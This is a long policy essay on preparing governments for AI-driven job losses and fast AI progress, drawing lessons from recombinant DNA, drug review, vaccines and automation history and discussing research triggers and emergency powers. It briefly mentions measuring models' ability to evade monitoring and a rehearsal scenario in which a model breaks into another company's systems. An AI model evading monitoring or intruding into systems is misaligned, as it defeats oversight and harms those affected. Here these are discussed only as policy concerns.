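IPPR's *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026) lists a forthcoming paper by Jung on a "pandemic preparedness approach" to AI and jobs. Health ministries prepare for unpredictable diseases by watching for outbreaks, keeping supplies and rehearsing. The equivalents for jobs would be fast payroll data, benefit rules that parliament has already approved, and computer systems tested with ten times the normal number of claims. Powell also wants the government to draft several tax plans now, because nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go to the labs or to the companies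 that use it.

The possible costs vary widely. Britain's basic benefit for a single adult aged 25 or over is about £425 a month. Paying it to eight million people would cost about £41 billion a year, not counting help with rent or children. People with savings or a working partner might get less or nothing. Tax revenue would fall at the same time, because the financial and professional firms most exposed to AI are among Britain's largest sources of tax, while most of the companies likely to profit from it are abroad.

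Governments can avoid committing that money early by tying spending to the size of the shock. Third Way, a centrist American think tank, proposes federal wage insurance and a national minimum for unemployment benefits, which would expand automatically when layoffs spike. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan argues for a new form of insurance against AI job losses. The table shows roughly what automatic support could cost in the United States, assuming a benefit of $500 a week and wage insurance that pays every recipient the old $10,000 maximum.

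| People who need help | 13 more weeks of benefits | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 100,000 | $0.65 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 million | $6.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 million | $32.5 billion | $50 billion |

Few people would use both in full, since wage insurance starts only when someone finds a job. Even the amount in the bottom row is small next to the $850 billion that the pandemic programmes paid out. The government would still have to pay in advance for staff and working computers, or the automatic rules would fail as the emergency rules did in 2020.

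Private money is arriving too, but on a much smaller scale. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* describes Raise Us, an American initiative with $500 million for pilot projects to help workers move to new jobs. Some of the money comes from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Split among a million workers, it would come to $500 each. It could sensibly be used to test which kinds of help work.

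### Could early action misfire?

Broad job losses from AI have not appeared. The payroll study that found the 19% gap also found no sign of widespread displacement, and French firms that use AI heavily are not noticeably smaller. A government that acted on the most alarming forecasts might pay people to leave occupations that turn out to need them, or make layoffs so expensive that firms hire even fewer beginners.

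The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that special aid for workers harmed by AI may go to the wrong group, and recommends strengthening the general safety net instead. The warning seems right, because a laid-off cleaner needs help at least as much as a laid-off software engineer, and officials who must decide whether AI caused each layoff will be slow and often wrong.

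However, more than 200 economists signed a statement in July calling for urgent preparation. They wrote that governments "cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (Wilson, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*). In 2020, building programmes during the emergency caused most of the delays and much of the fraud, which supports their view.

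The two positions are compatible on most of the measures discussed here. A working claims system, a trigger that does not switch itself off and an occupation code on payroll returns would all be useful even in an ordinary recession. The dispute is over measures that make sense only if AI destroys many jobs, such as new taxes on automation or mass retraining, and a government can reasonably wait for the payroll data before adopting those.

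## What do earlier technologies show?

Institutions dealt best with earlier technologies when they could see the change happening, had money set aside for the response and could correct their first attempt. People who took no part in the negotiations often ended up worse off. The evidence comes from genetic engineering, drug review, Covid-19 vaccines, genome sequencing, dock work and telephone switching, none of which closely resembles AI.

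### Genetic engineering: rules that were hard to loosen

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to insert genes from one species into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In June 1971, a microbiologist telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to his planned experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The caller feared that the virus's genes could end up in bacteria that live in the human gut, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

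Nobody knew how likely such an accident was. In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments, and scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. NIH, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 based on that agreement.

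The guidelines required stricter precautions for experiments suspected to be more dangerous. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary hospital bench to airtight cabinets that scientists could reach into only through built-in gloves. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, for example because sunlight killed them. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants. Companies could ignore the guidelines, though most chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

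Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, conceded in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had hardly consulted experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The guidelines also contained no procedure for changing them. A workshop of experts agreed in June 1977 that K-12 was harmless, but the revised rules took effect only in January 1979, after public hearings, lawsuits and a long legal review.

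The new version of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA let anyone propose a change, which NIH would publish for comment at least 30 days before its advisory committee met. NIH then amended the rules about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80% of studies, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

By 1983, thousands of laboratories had done such experiments, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. That delay seems reasonable, since nobody in 1975 could rule out a disaster. The year and a half between the experts' agreement on K-12 and the new rules is harder to defend.

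Walters thinks the arrangement worked partly because the federal government provided most of the money for this research. Frontier labs don't depend on grants, so no funder has similar power over them. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports that Berg later drew the same contrast, noting that most of the biologists worked in public institutions, while most AI scientists work for companies.

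### Drug companies pay for their own reviewers

In 1991, the FDA took about two years to approve a typical new drug. The AIDS epidemic had made this delay a public scandal, and protesters had surrounded the agency's headquarters in 1988. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which it could use only to speed up reviews, as Cantor (1997) explains in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines, and it used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers.

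Reviews became much faster. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002) gives the average times that GAO found.

| Type of application | 1993 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27 months | 14 months |
| Priority, for drugs that promise a large improvement | 20 months | 6 months |

Drug approval times would have fallen somewhat even without the user fee law. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall between 1991 and 2002 to the law, or six or seven months per drug. Most of that gain came in the first five years.

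The evidence on safety is less clear. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that a higher share of drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons since the law passed, but the size of the increase depended on the years compared. Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticised the law, highlights a rise in withdrawals from 1.56% of drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. But both periods come after the law, and the percentages represent only about two and seven drugs. If the true risk had not changed, chance would produce a rise at least that large about one time in ten.

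A larger study of 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009 found more safety warnings and withdrawals after the law than before, according to Clinical Research News' *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (2014). Some of the study's authors worked for Public Citizen, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Study Suggests That PDUFA's Expedited Process Encourages Approval of Dangerous Drugs*. The additional warnings could mean that the drugs were more dangerous, or that doctors and officials had become better at spotting danger.

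The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the FDA disputed some of their data. Reviewers with little time left may not pursue their doubts about a drug.

Even so, the law probably did more good than harm. Longer reviews delay good drugs but protect patients from bad ones, and *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* weighs these two effects against each other. It estimates that faster approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

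Public Citizen also argues that the FDA has a reason to lower its standards, because companies could stop supporting the fees that fund its reviews. In a 1998 survey, FDA doctors told Public Citizen that they had opposed 27 drugs the agency approved in the previous three years. That alone doesn't prove capture, since expert reviewers often disagree. A company also pays the fee whether or not its drug succeeds. But the law authorising the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its renewal with the industry. By 2014, companies supplied more than 60% of what the agency's drug centre spent on reviews, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014). Because the FDA would lose most of its reviewers if the talks failed, it is in a weak position to ask for longer deadlines.

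Drug companies accepted the fees because they can't sell a drug without approval, so faster reviews meant earlier sales. An American lab needs no approval to use a new model for its own research, so it would gain nothing from faster reviews of such models. Congress would have to impose the fee against the labs' wishes.

### Vaccines bought before anyone knew they worked

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. No vaccine had gone from the laboratory to approval in less than about four years. Much of that time is normally spent waiting, because companies hesitate to build factories before they know their vaccines work, and regulators usually wait for a complete application before they start reviewing it.

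Governments removed both waits. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed about $18 billion in 2020 and backed six vaccines, mostly before their large trials had produced results. It paid some companies to manufacture doses that they might have to throw away. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine was authorised and delivered, so Pfizer had a guaranteed buyer but still bore the risk of failure.

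Backing six vaccines insured against the failure of any one. If each had a 40% chance of success and the chances were independent, there was a 95% chance that at least one would work. The true figure was lower, because all six aimed at the same part of the virus and could have failed together. Building a $1 billion factory for a vaccine with a 40% chance of success wastes $600 million on average, which is cheap if it ends a pandemic several months sooner.

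Regulators in Europe and Britain used a "rolling review", in which they read laboratory and manufacturing data as companies finished them and read the trial results last. Britain authorised the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, 23 days after the company announced its first results. The trial had about 44,000 volunteers, and it finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast. Of the 170 infections, 162 were among people who had received a placebo and 8 among the vaccinated, which gives an effectiveness of 95%.

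Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year. Poorer countries waited much longer for doses because richer governments had bought the early supply. Safety monitoring worked reasonably well. In April 2021, American officials paused use of one vaccine after finding six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million doses given.

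The speed also depended on earlier research. Scientists had studied messenger RNA vaccines for decades, and had already learned from work on a related virus how to stabilise the protein that most of the vaccines used. They were therefore ready to use the money when it arrived.

An AI regulator could copy the rolling review by reading a lab's evidence during training, before the lab starts using the model. But the regulator would have no measure as clear as a count of infections, and faster reading helps less when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR found Anthropic's to be.

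### When genomes became cheap

Until 2007, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell roughly in line with the cost of computing. Then laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, tracked the cost at the centres it funded. The last column shows what the cost would have been if it had halved every two years, following a rule of thumb for computing.

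| Date | Cost of one genome | Cost at computing's pace |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $7.1 million |
| October 2011 | About $7,700 | $1.8 million |
| May 2022 | About $525 | About $46,000 |

These figures leave out most of the work of interpreting the results. In 2010, the geneticist Elaine Mardis asked whether a $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis. At those prices, making sequencing free would cut the total cost by only about 1%.

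Funders were slow to move money to the new bottleneck. In February 2011, the government centre that ran the main public archive of raw sequence data said it would close the archive for lack of money. NIH rescued it later that year. In December 2011, the genome institute announced a $416 million, four-year plan that kept its large sequencing centres but gave more weight to inherited diseases, medical use and analysis software. From 2014, NIH's wider Big Data to Knowledge programme paid for tools and training.

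The main funder took about four years to adjust, even though it published the cost figures and could redirect its own budget without asking anyone. The delay did not ruin the field, and cheap sequencing later helped scientists track variants of the coronavirus. But the interpretation of genomes has never fully caught up with sequencing. Patients who have their genomes sequenced still often learn that they carry a genetic variant whose effect nobody knows.

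Sequencing machines produced data that people then had to analyze. AI can produce results and do part of the analysis, so the slowest step may change again before a four-year plan ends. Funders would do better to check every year which step is slowest than to assume it will always be analysis.

### What the dockworkers sold

In the 1950s, longshoremen on the US Pacific coast moved most cargo by hand, under rules that protected their jobs. Cargo that arrived at the dock stacked on a pallet might have to come off so that longshoremen could stack it again. In some ports half a gang rested while the other half worked. Shipping lines wanted to use machines and larger loads, and the first container ships had just entered service.

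Harry Bridges, who led the longshoremen's union, decided to sell the union's work rules while employers would still pay for them. In October 1960 the union and the employers signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*. Employers could now change their methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. If the two sides disagreed about the size of a gang for a new method, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided. The union kept minimum gangs for ordinary cargo and a ban on "speed up". The agreement defined "speed up" as an onerous workload for the individual worker, which did not include higher output from better machines.

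In return, the employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. Together with $1.5 million already saved, these payments came to $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week. The employers could cut their contribution by up to $13,650 for every day of a strike that broke the agreement, which gave the union a reason to honor it.

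The guarantee applied if hours fell below an agreed level because of the new methods, but not if they fell because trade was weak. The two sides could have fought bitterly over which cause was to blame, much as people now dispute whether AI caused a layoff. They avoided this by luck, because cargo grew so much in the 1960s that hardly anyone needed the guarantee. When the agreement ended, the union paid 10,000 full-time longshoremen a bonus of $1,200 each, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. That is $12 million, or about two-fifths of the fund. The next agreement dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement bonus to $13,000.

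The deal covered only "present fully registered" men. Partly registered workers, known as B men, did much the same job when there weren't enough fully registered men, but according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, they could not claim from the fund. Young people who might have become longshoremen also got nothing, because the union was selling jobs they would otherwise have had.

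Labor peace on the docks lasted about eleven years. In 1971 the longshoremen began the longest strike in West Coast history, partly over "steady men", whom employers hired directly instead of through the union's hiring hall to run the new equipment. By then containers had changed the work far more than either side had expected in 1960.

Longshoremen in 1960 could stop a ship from unloading, and the ship had few other ports to go to. Most office workers don't have that power over their employers, who can send the work abroad or to an AI system. Most also have no union to negotiate payment for giving up old work rules. Those who do could learn from Bridges, who bargained before machines had weakened his union.

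### The switchboard operators

Until the 1920s, most American telephone calls went through an operator, who connected two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women. Then AT&T, the main telephone company, began replacing operators with mechanical switches and dial telephones. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took only a few minutes.

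Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. They found that in smaller cities, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the switch. About 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women disappeared. Because operators often stayed only a year or two, the change may have closed off a first job to as many as 10% to 15% of women in the worst-affected generations.

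The effect on women who were already operators is harder to trace because many married and changed their names. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to follow about 27,500 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, and compared cities that had switched with cities that had not.

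| Group | What happened after a city switched |
|---|---|
| Operators over 25 | About 7 percentage points less likely to have any job at the next census |
| Operators still working, all ages | In occupations that paid about 5% less |
| Young women who came later | No fall in the share with jobs |

The later generations mostly found work as secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, or in lower-paid restaurant jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, though their data could not rule out a change of up to 10% either way. Demand also mattered. In the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, fewer young women had jobs after the switch.

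Public institutions did very little. The United States had no national system of unemployment insurance until 1935. Telephone companies moved some operators to other exchanges and asked local businesses to hire others. A government survey of 78 women who had lost their jobs found that, a year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 were working elsewhere. Many had spent time out of work and earned less afterwards.

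So far, AI seems to be hurting young people looking for a first job more than experienced staff, which is the opposite of the earlier pattern. That may change if employers start to dismiss people. Young women in the 1920s could also become typists, because a mechanical switch could not type. AI can already do much of the work in the office jobs graduates would turn to next, so the later generations' experience is less reassuring than it looks.

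### What the responses had in common

Four conditions recur: an event that people could see, money reserved for the response, someone able to bargain, and time.

| Case | What people could see | Reserved money | Who could bargain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A public letter from leading scientists | Research grants that NIH could withhold | Scientists and NIH | 16 months from Asilomar to the guidelines |
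| Drug review | Waits of two years | Company fees | Companies and Congress | Most of the gain within five years |
| Covid-19 vaccines | A pandemic | About $18 billion in the US | Governments, as buyers | 11 months |
| Genome sequencing | Published costs | Existing research budgets | Nobody had to | About four years |
| Dockworkers | New machines and ships | $29 million | A union that could stop the ports | A deal before most containers arrived |
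| Telephone operators | A date for each city | None | Hardly anyone | Two or three years for each exchange |

The telephone operators are the most instructive case, because they had plenty of warning and still did badly. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switching nationwide because so much of its other work depended on the operators. But no fund existed to help the women, and company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s. The slow pace helped the next generation, who could choose another job from the start, much more than it helped women who had spent ten years at a switchboard.

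Having a party able to bargain matters most when a technology benefits one group and harms another. The genome institute didn't have to bargain because it could move its own money. On the docks, employers would have kept nearly all the savings if the union had been weak, and the B men show what happened to workers whom nobody represented.

The ability to revise a decision may matter as much as any of the four conditions. NIH's first guidelines lacked it and stayed unchanged for 30 months. The drug law expires every five years, which gives companies their leverage but also let Congress correct a mistake. The original fees could not pay for monitoring drugs after approval. By 2002, the FDA was planning to spend $71 million of fee income on this monitoring over five years.

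### Successes are easier to remember

These cases are a poor sample because meetings that produced unworkable rules have probably been forgotten. Writers on technology policy often mention Asilomar, and one speaker at its fiftieth anniversary called it a "mythical sort of event" (Michigan Public, 2025). Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, also describes the meeting as near-mythic, and sees its main legacy as a model of scientists regulating themselves.

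Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people who were involved. Fredrickson ran NIH, Talbot worked there and Walters sat on its committee. They are frank about the mistakes, but none of them was likely to conclude that the effort was pointless. The telephone study does not have this problem, and its result is the least reassuring.

Similar responses have failed elsewhere. In 1976, American officials feared a swine flu pandemic after an outbreak at an army base. Congress paid for a national vaccination campaign before anyone knew whether the virus would spread. It did not, but more than 40 million people received the vaccine, and a few hundred developed a rare paralysis that doctors linked to it. The government stopped the campaign in December. As in 2020, officials had a visible event and money, and they acted quickly, but they misjudged the threat and had no plan for pausing if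 the virus failed to appear.

British dockers also bargained hard, and by the early 1970s those at ports in a national employment scheme had something close to a job for life. But much of the new container trade went to Felixstowe, which was outside the scheme, and London's old docks closed. A strong union helped dockers on the American Pacific coast partly because its contract covered every major port there.

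A fairer test would start with a list of technological shocks, chosen without looking at how they turned out, and count how often each kind of response worked. The six cases can show how a response might work, but estimating how often responses work requires such a count.

### A technology that keeps changing

None of these technologies sped up its own development as AI does. The dial telephone, for example, did not help anyone design a better switch. Recombinant DNA came closest, because laboratories eventually used engineered bacteria to make the enzymes they needed for further experiments, but people still had to devise and run those experiments.

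NIH could relax its rules with confidence because what it regulated stayed the same. The K-12 strain came from a patient in the 1920s, and laboratories were still using it in 1981, so each year of safe experiments added evidence that later ones would be safe. A year of safe experience with one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor, which may have abilities that the old one lacked. An AI regulator may therefore need to tighten its rules as evidence arrives, which is politically harder than loosening them.

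Delays that did little harm in the 1970s could also matter more now. NIH took 16 months to turn the Asilomar agreement into guidelines. In that time, AI time horizons would grow about 22-fold at METR's latest doubling time, or about fivefold at the older one. Even at the slower rate, a regulator's first draft would apply to models very different from those it was written for.

The precedents are a better guide if progress is gradual, because institutions would then have years to copy what works, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. If progress is fast, the 1960 dock agreement and the vaccine contracts are the most useful models, because in both cases people settled the terms and committed the money before they knew the outcome.

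## What would preparation consist of, and who disagrees?

Most of the useful preparation is cheap. Before a surge arrives, governments can arrange for extra staff, write emergency powers, practise using them, and agree on what evidence would trigger them. People disagree much more about whether to build the means to slow AI research, and about whether existing agencies can handle a surge.

### When is it worth paying to prepare?

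Suppose an agency could spend $100 million a year on extra reviewers. If a surge comes, they would prevent $1 billion of losses. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a surge that year is above 10%. But the reviewers would also clear ordinary backlogs, and if that work is worth $60 million a year, the net cost is $40 million and a 4% chance is enough. In general, preparing pays if

*p* > (*C* − *B*) / *S*,

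where *p* is the yearly chance of a surge, *C* is the cost, *B* is the benefit if no surge comes, and *S* is the extra loss that preparation would prevent if one does. The table applies this to three measures with invented figures.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Benefit without a surge | Loss prevented in a surge | Pays if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and rehearsing emergency rules | $10 million | None | $500 million | 2% |
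| Extra reviewers | $100 million | $60 million | $1 billion | 4% |
| A reserve office that normally stands idle | $400 million | None | $1.2 billion | 33% |

Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, or about 10% a year. An agency that thinks its own surge is about that likely should choose the first two measures and reject the third.

The first two measures are low-regret, and their main attraction is political. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both vote for them without first agreeing about AI.

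The formula is easy to abuse when the possible loss is enormous. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion would justify spending $10 billion on anything that prevented the loss. *S* is the figure to question in such cases, because a measure that would not work wastes money however likely the disaster is.

### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

Fist and colleagues built their August 2026 plan for the Institute for Progress around five criteria. A measure should

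- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas.

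| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about automated research | 2 | Protect whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | Enlarge CAISI |
| Risk management | 1 | Write guidelines for very fast progress |
| Verification technology | 6 | Build a data centre whose use outsiders can check |
| Resilience | 2 | Detect new pathogens early |
| America's lead in AI | 7 | Tighten controls on chip-making equipment |
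| International cooperation | 2 | Develop guidelines with China |

The pathogen proposal easily meets the criteria. For $80 million a year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would add genetic sequencing to its existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and clinics. If an earlier warning saved $10 billion in a serious pandemic, the system would pay for itself even with only one such pandemic every 125 years. It would work equally well against natural viruses and those designed with AI.

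The controls on chips and chip-making equipment are harder to call low-regret. Manufacturers lose sales whether or not AI research accelerates, and AI spreads more slowly in countries that can't buy the chips. Fist and colleagues reply that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American users. They also think a longer lead would give the United States time to manage the risks. They may be right, but their argument depends on a particular view of the rivalry with China, and the controls could make the cooperation listed in the last row of the table harder to get.

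Their plans for CAISI may conflict with the fifth criterion. CAISI would place staff inside the labs, sign contracts with them, subsidise some of their safety research and advise on export controls for AI products. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a lab would find it hard to refuse an informal request from a body that advises on export controls. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping CAISI's testers separate from the officials who decide on restrictions.

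### How a trigger works

Stock exchanges have an automatic trigger. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes, as they did four times in March 2020. A trigger for AI research needs the same four parts, though each is harder to design.

| Part | Stock market | A possible trigger for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Fall in the S&P 500 | How much faster a lab's models improve than in an agreed earlier period, including unreleased models |
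| Who certifies it | The exchanges, from live prices | Outside assessors with access to the lab's data, within 30 days |
| What follows automatically | Trading stops | Monthly reports to the regulator, and government testers at the lab |
| When it lapses | After 15 minutes | After six months, unless the assessors find that the condition still holds |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that labs should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposes that labs set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

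Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives approximate figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

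| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

The other two drawbacks oaoage lists are that a lab can change its measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Labs also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can currently compare only the slopes of their curves.

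Limits on training computation have a similar weakness. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, so some of the strongest models may fall below it, depending on how officials count later stages of training. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computation alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

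### How a trigger fails

A known limit can change what people do. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market trigger that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Once prices neared the limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down further. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. A lab that expected a limit to stop its next training run would have a similar reason to start it early.

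Several measures together are harder to game than a single one. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power.

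With several measures, somebody has to decide how many must cross the threshold. Suppose there are three, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real acceleration and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Rule | Detects a real acceleration | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Two of three is the best general rule. But the table is based on the measures failing independently, which may not happen if the same lab supplies all the data.

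Confirmation can also come too late, as it may have with Anthropic's own threshold, and requiring near-certainty makes the delay longer. If the relative uncertainty were the same as in METR's main estimate for Anthropic, a rule requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above 2 would take effect only when the central estimate reached about 2.5. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so the uncertainty could grow.

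Two stages would be better. When a doubling becomes plausible, the lab should have to report more often and let testers in, since a false alarm would do little harm. Limits on the research itself should require stronger evidence.

### Extra staff at short notice

In the second half of March 2020, about 950,000 people in Britain applied for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, compared with about 100,000 in a normal fortnight. The Department for Work and Pensions moved around 10,000 of its staff onto claims and relaxed its checks, and most new claimants were still paid on time. Moving staff worked because they already had security clearance and knew the computer systems. The weaker checks let in a lot of fraud and error, and overpayments rose from 9.4% of spending on the benefit to 14.5% the following year.

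The United States has a more formal scheme for natural disasters, the Surge Capacity Force, which trains volunteers from across the federal government before they are needed. More than 4,000 of them helped after the hurricanes of 2017. A similar reserve for AI could draw on university researchers, national laboratories and former lab employees. Its members would need to get clearance, sign contracts and declare their financial interests in advance, since these steps can take longer than an emergency lasts. A reserve would not work for every institution. A patent office, for example, can't train a new examiner in a week.

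### Powers that expire

Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them.

An end date does little to limit an emergency power if the person who holds it can also renew it. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Emergency powers over AI should therefore end unless the legislature votes to renew them.

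Britain may also lack the right powers. A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the government could not intervene properly in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. TIME reports that the think tank wanted officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. There may soon be a chance to legislate, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to lead on AI regulation in 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

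The definition of an emergency matters as much as the end date. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, defines a crisis as an emergency that has overwhelmed existing systems. That is a sensible condition for restricting a model, but officials need to be able to demand information earlier, so that they can see the crisis coming.

Governments can also draft agreements before they have the political will to sign them. Chatham House, another London think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" strategies for AI and gives the example of a treaty amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials and their partners had a draft ready years before countries agreed to the amendment in 2016.

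### Rehearsals

In 2019, American officials spent months on Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic starting in China. It revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Britain had run a similar exercise, Cygnus, in 2016, and found that its plans were inadequate for a severe pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, both governments still had many of these problems.

Each problem a rehearsal exposes needs a deadline and a named person responsible for fixing it, and a second rehearsal is needed to check that the fixes worked. An exercise for AI could begin with a lab reporting on a Friday evening that an internal model has broken into another company's systems. Officials would have to find out who can order the lab to stop, whether government testers can run the model safely, and who warns other countries. A two-day exercise for 100 people takes 200 days of staff time,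 about one employee's working year.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society may need to buy time and that no company or country can easily slow down alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that everyone slowed down, but it gains by going faster whatever the others do.

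Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the letter's first signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. On the first day, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

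The number of signatures is good evidence that many people inside the labs are worried, though most employees did not sign. The companies' support is weaker evidence that they would accept a limit, since supporting the letter does not yet require them to give anything up. The companies may also need legal protection to cooperate. One OpenAI signatory mentioned antitrust law, under which an agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel.

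Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was too weak. Soares wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop, and objected to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could control AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the danger, but thought far fewer people would have signed the letter if it had included the word "stop".

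### Pacing with conditions

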